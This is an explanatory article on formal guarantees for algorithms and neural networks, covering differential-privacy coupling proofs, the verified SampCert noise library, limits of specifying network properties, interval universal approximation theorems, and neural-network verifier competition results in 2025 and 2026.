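Differential privacy also compares a dataset with a version that differs by one record, but its purpose is to protect the person the record describes. If a hospital publishes the exact number of patients with a certain condition, someone who already knows whether every patient but one has it could work out whether the remaining patient does too. The hospital can prevent this by adding random noise to the count.

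A randomised algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every possible output j,

P(M(D) = j) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) = j).

The limit applies in both directions because the databases are interchangeable. A smaller ε gives more privacy because it lowers the factor e^ε, which is about 1.11 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.72 when ε is 1.

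Suppose the true count is 100 without a certain patient and 101 with them. With Laplace noise, the probability of publishing v is proportional to e^(−ε|v − z|), where z is the true count, so results further from z are less likely. The result 103 is 3 away from 100 and 2 away from 101, so it is e^ε times as likely with the patient in the database as without. For any other result, the two distances also differ by at most 1, so the probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^ε, and the published count is ε-differentially private.

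This argument is a simple coupling proof. A coupling pairs each possible result of one run with a result of the other, and the probabilities of paired results differ by at most a factor of e^c. The proof above pairs each result with itself, which gives c = ε. Another coupling pairs each result with the next number up. Publishing 103 when the true count is 100 is as likely as publishing 104 when it is 101, so c = 0, but the paired results are no longer equal.

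In *Synthesizing Coupling Proofs of Differential Privacy* (2017), Albarghouthi and Hsu automated the choice of couplings. One of their examples is Report Noisy Max, which adds noise to a list of counts, such as the number of people with each medical condition, and publishes only which count came out highest. One person's record can change each count by at most 1. The algorithm uses wider noise, so pairing equal results raises the privacy bound by at most ε/2 per count. These increases add up, so doing this for 100 conditions would prove only 50ε-differential privacy.

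A better proof considers one possible winner at a time, say asthma. For every other condition, it uses the free coupling, so the noisy counts in the two runs differ by at most 1. For asthma, it pairs each noisy count in the first run with one exactly 1 higher in the second. The true asthma counts may differ by 1 in the opposite direction, so the coupling may have to make up a difference of 2, which adds 2 × ε/2 = ε to the privacy bound. If asthma wins the first run, it also wins the second, because its noisy count is 1 higher and no other noisy count has risen by more than 1. The total bound is ε, however long the list.

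To find such proofs automatically, Albarghouthi and Hsu write logical constraints describing how paired runs move through the program. At the end, the total cost must be at most ε, and the second run must return the chosen output whenever the first does. They use only a few families of couplings already proved valid, so the solver can work with ordinary logic instead of probabilities. The solver finds a rule for choosing couplings that works for a few passes through the program's loop, then tries to prove that the rule works for any number of passes. If the proof fails, it repeats the search with more passes. For Report Noisy Max, it found the proof just described.

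They built this on top of the fairness verifier FairSquare and proved nine algorithms private:

| Algorithm | What it publishes | Privacy proved | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartialSum | The sum of a list | ε | 12 |
| PrefixSum | Every running total | ε | 15 |
| SmartSum | Running totals with less noise | 2ε | 834 |
| ReportNoisyMax | Which item scores highest | ε | 24 |
| ExpMech | The same, with a different kind of noise | ε | 27 |
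| AboveThreshold | The first count above a threshold | ε | 34 |
| AboveThresholdN | The first N such counts | ε | 611 |
| NumericSparse | The first such count and its noisy value | ε | 7 |
| NumericSparseN | The first N such counts and their noisy values | ε | 1,384 |

The last four belong to a family called Sparse Vector, whose history shows why automatic proofs are useful. Researchers proposed at least six versions, each with a proof of privacy, and others later found that only two of the proofs were correct. One mistake was to publish the same noisy value that the algorithm had compared with the threshold, instead of adding fresh noise.

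These proofs assume that the computer draws noise from exactly the right distribution. In practice, rounding can make some outputs possible for one true count and impossible for another, which breaks the guarantee completely. De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, including Albarghouthi, addressed this problem in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024), which appeared at a 2025 conference. Their library, SampCert, contains more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People wrote these proofs, whereas Albarghouthi and Hsu's tool found its proofs automatically.

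SampCert generates Laplace and Gaussian noise in whole numbers, using exact arithmetic. A basic component repeats a random trial until it fails and returns the number of attempts. If each trial succeeds with probability t, the probability of returning n should be (1 − t)t^(n−1). The proof first shows that this probability is correct once the loop is allowed n + 1 passes, and then that allowing more passes doesn't change it. SampCert builds the full noise generators from such components and proves that their output has the right distribution. It also proves privacy results under the definition above and under a looser one that limits average rather than worst-case privacy loss.

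The proofs also helped make the program faster. One method of generating Laplace noise is faster when the noise is narrow, and another is faster when it is wide. De Medeiros and colleagues had proved that both give the same distribution, so the program could switch between them safely. The resulting Gaussian generator was more than twice as fast as an earlier implementation of the same algorithm.

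Amazon Web Services uses the verified noise generators in its differential privacy products. When the paper appeared, the company had not deployed SampCert's verified code for answering database queries, which would have been harder to fit into its highly optimised database. The deployed generators depend on software that translates them from Lean to Dafny and then to Python.

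## What does Albarghouthi say formal guarantees can and cannot offer?

In the 2021 textbook, Albarghouthi calls it "an unrealistic task" to prove functional correctness in deep learning, which would mean proving that a network computes exactly the function it should. Nobody can define that function for tasks such as recognising cats or translating English into Hindi, so researchers can only verify narrower properties.

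Robustness is the most studied of these. Others concern safety, such as keeping a factory robot below a speed limit near workers, or consistency, such as never reporting that A is on top of B, B on top of C and C on top of A. Another example comes from physics. A network receives a pendulum's vertical position v, horizontal position h and angular velocity w, and predicts their values a moment later. The pendulum should never gain energy:

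```
{ true }
v′, h′, w′ ← f(v, h, w)
{ E(h′, w′) ≤ E(h, w) }
```

With the precondition "true", the property covers every possible state, whereas a robustness proof covers only inputs close to a given one. Even so, a network that always predicts a pendulum hanging at rest at its lowest point would satisfy the property, since no other state has less energy. The proof rules out one kind of mistake but doesn't show that the predictions are accurate.

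### Choosing what to prove

Albarghouthi agrees with those in the field who argue that "specification is harder than verification". For the collision-avoidance system, only someone who knows about aircraft could have come up with the properties, and even an expert may miss rare cases.

Suppose a company wants to replace an image classifier with a smaller, faster one and prove the two are equivalent. Requiring the same label on every possible image is impractical because most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, and two useful classifiers will almost certainly disagree on some of them. Albarghouthi instead starts from a finite set of real images. For any image in the set, the old network's label for one slightly altered copy must match the new network's label for another. This is more practical, but the result depends on which images the company chose, and both networks could agree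 on a wrong label.

Robustness has a similar problem, because someone has to define a small change. Researchers usually measure the distance between two images with a formula called an ℓp norm. One common choice, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change in any single pixel. Rotating a handwritten digit by a few degrees moves the edges of its strokes, so some pixels go from almost black to almost white. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a change of nearly 1, so a limit of 0.1 excludes the rotated digit. Raising the limit to 0.5 doesn't help, because a plain grey image is then within the limit of every other image, and a robust classifier would have to give a 3 and an 8 the same label as the grey image.

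Such distances make even less sense for language and source code. Replacing "delightful" with "enjoyable" in a film review shouldn't change a classifier's verdict, but adding "not" should, and each edit involves only one word. A malware classifier should ideally give the same verdict on similar programs that do the same thing, but no algorithm can always determine whether two programs do the same thing. The Wisconsin group's language for text edits avoids distances by letting users list the edits they care about, but users still have to decide which edits belong on the list.

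It is unclear whether specification is harder than verification in general. The usual robustness property for images takes one line to write, but proving it can take exponential time. Albarghouthi's claim is more convincing for fairness or malware detection, where a fast verifier would be of little use without a good definition.

### Beyond a single network

The textbook's closing chapter lists several other limits. Networks were already reaching billions of parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and abstraction-based methods tended to lose precision with each operation.

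A network is also usually part of a larger system. In a self-driving car, software encodes the video before the network receives it, and other software turns the network's decisions into steering and braking. A serious attempt to verify the car has to cover all of these parts, which may need different methods.

Training can also go wrong. In Albarghouthi's example, an attacker adds the line print("LOL") to harmless programs in a malware detector's training data. The detector learns to treat the line as a sign that a program is harmless, and the attacker then adds it to real malware. When he wrote the book, researchers had begun to prove resistance to such attacks only for simple models, such as the decision trees described earlier.

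Verification is even harder in changing environments. To prove that a car stays in its lane, one has to find a set of safe states that includes the starting state, then prove that every steering decision made in the set leads to another state in the set. This requires a mathematical model of how the car and its surroundings, including other drivers, behave. If the network keeps learning by trial and error, it must also avoid dangerous experiments.

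Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of test problems about whether a neural controller keeps a drone stable. The designers replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, to keep the problems simple enough for verifiers. A proof therefore applies to this approximate model, and to a real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

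Finally, Albarghouthi mentions guarantees that hold with high probability rather than with certainty. In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If one label wins by a large enough margin, small changes to the input can't make another label win. The program estimates the margin from a sample, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

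### A network that intervals can verify

Albarghouthi has also studied whether every function has, in principle, some network for which interval analysis works well. The question arises because interval bounds depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. In the x − x example, a network that output 0 directly would have had exact bounds.

Mathematicians have known since 1989 that a neural network can approximate any continuous function with bounded inputs as closely as desired, a result called the universal approximation theorem. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020) that, for any such function, some ReLU network that approximates it also has interval bounds close to the function's true range. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues extended this to nearly all activation functions in common use in *Interval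 Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020), which they presented at the programming-languages conference POPL in 2022.

To state the theorem exactly, let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set C of inputs, and let δ be any positive error. A box B is a set of inputs given by one interval per input. Write l and u for the smallest and largest values of f on B, and N#(B) for the result of running interval analysis on a network N. Then there is a network N such that, for every box B inside C,

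[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ N#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

Each interval bound is within δ of the true bound. If B is a single point, this is the ordinary universal approximation theorem.

The activation function must be "squashable", meaning that it can be used to build a function that never decreases and levels off at a different value on each side. The sigmoid is already such a function. The ReLU isn't, but ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is. It is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. Stretching such a curve makes it rise more steeply, so that it behaves almost like a switch.

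The network consists of many such switches. Suppose f ranges from 0 to 1. The construction sets thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and builds a detector for each that outputs nearly 1 where f is above the threshold and nearly 0 where f is below it. The network adds up the detectors' outputs and multiplies the total by 0.1. If f is 0.57 at some input, five detectors switch on and the network outputs about 0.5.

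On a box where f ranges from 0.42 to 0.68, the first four detectors are always on and those from 0.7 upwards are always off. Only the detectors for 0.5 and 0.6 are uncertain, and each can contribute only between 0 and 0.1 because the activation function levels off. Interval analysis therefore gives about [0.4, 0.6], which is close to the true range and gets closer with more thresholds.

Building a detector means dividing the input space into a grid and adding a small piece of network for each cell where f is above the threshold. Splitting each of m inputs into just two parts gives 2^m cells. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, that is about 10^236 cells, so nobody could build the network.

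### Why nobody can build it efficiently

Wang and colleagues ruled out an efficient construction that works in general. They used a simpler problem, which is to find a network's smallest and largest outputs to within δ when its inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. If δ is at least 1/2, answering 1/2 for both is always close enough. The problem is NP-hard for any smaller δ, even one just below 1/2.

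Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input, and the activation functions imitate "and", "or" and "not". The network's largest output is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment makes the formula true, and at most 1/2 − δ otherwise. Even a rough estimate of the largest output is therefore enough to decide whether the formula can be true, which is a standard NP-hard problem. By a similar argument, this estimation is at least as hard as checking that a formula is always true.

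If someone could efficiently convert any network into one with accurate interval bounds, a single run of interval analysis would solve these problems. The difficulty remains even if the original network is robust. The result concerns the worst case, so particular networks may be much easier.

The theorem also implies that if an ideal robust classifier exists, some network gives the same labels and interval analysis can prove that network robust. But the construction starts from the ideal classifier, which nobody has, and the theorem does not show that training would find such a network.

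Mirman and colleagues later argued in *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (2022) that progress had stagnated, and questioned whether interval analysis was viable. They proved that no network for a non-invertible function (one that gives some different inputs the same output) can have exact interval bounds everywhere. They also found simple datasets that a network can classify robustly, but for which interval analysis can never prove that robustness. These results are consistent with the earlier theorem, which allows an error as small as one likes but not zero.

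Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*. They studied floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that computers use. Rounding breaks the earlier proofs, one of which computes the smaller of x and y as ((x + y) − |x − y|)/2. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, if x is 1 and y is 0.0001, both x + y and x − y round to 1, so the formula gives 0 instead of 0.0001.

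Hwang and colleagues therefore designed a new construction, which gave a stronger result than before. For any function on inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, some floating-point network has interval bounds that exactly match the range of the rounded function. An exact match is possible because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers between −1 and 1. They concluded that there is no fundamental limit on what provably robust networks can express.

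On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Hwang and colleagues reported over 99% accuracy for the best ordinary networks and under 63% for the best provably robust ones. Their theorem suggests that better networks exist, but after years of work on training methods, Mirman and colleagues had reason to doubt that intervals would lead to them.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

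The leading verifiers now use more than intervals. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen tools on 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN won, as it did in 2025. It bounds each value with linear functions of the inputs, then splits the problem wherever the bounds are too loose.

The x − x network shows why splitting the input range helps. For inputs in [0, 1], interval analysis gives an output range of [−1, 1]. For each tenth of the input range, it gives [−0.1, 0.1], so ten analyses prove that the output never exceeds 0.1. A network with many inputs would need far too many pieces, so verifiers often split on whether a ReLU is on or off instead. This combines the textbook's two families of methods.

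The competition's test problems give an idea of what researchers were attempting:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Images, vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 |
| Images, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
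| Images, VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 |

The tools did not necessarily solve every problem for each network in the table. A network's size can also mislead, because some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel. VGG-16, which was added to the competition in 2022, has far fewer parameters than the billions Albarghouthi wrote about in 2021. Precision also remains a problem. Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)²*, described the guarantees from existing linear and semidefinite approximations of ReLU networks as overly conservative and proposed a tighter method that often matched the exact answer.

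There has been progress on specification. A new version of the competition's format, released in 2026, can directly express a property involving two networks, such as the equivalence property in the textbook, which the old format couldn't. The tasks now include malware detection, which Albarghouthi had named as an open question, though the problems set ranges for the network's input numbers and don't cover every program that behaves like a given piece of malware.

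Rounding has caused trouble for the competition too. The network from the earlier example, max(0, 2x + 1), outputs at most 3 for x between 0 and 1. Earlier rules allowed small violations of the specification, so a tool could submit an x slightly above 1 as a counterexample to this true property. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the precondition exactly. If the output breaks the postcondition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

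Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. The organisers have no similar check for a claim that a property is true, and accept it unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Trust in the claim therefore depends on the tool being correct. Vibecheck, which came second, is a verifier that its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Its high ranking is good evidence that it works, since each wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one gains only 10, but it doesn't prove that the code is sound.

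For larger networks, the tool NNV can fall back on a probabilistic method called conformal prediction. The method runs the network on random inputs and estimates a range that will contain the output for another random input with a stated probability. This estimate is useful against ordinary variation but weaker against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random.

Large language models are far larger than the networks in the table. They are transformers, a type of network that α,β-CROWN and another leading tool, PyRAT, can analyse. But the designers of the competition's vision transformers deliberately kept them small, with two or three layers and three attention heads (the components that relate parts of the input to each other). These networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the verification problems allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255. A verifier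 that could handle a full-sized language model would still need an exact postcondition, which nobody has for tasks such as translation.
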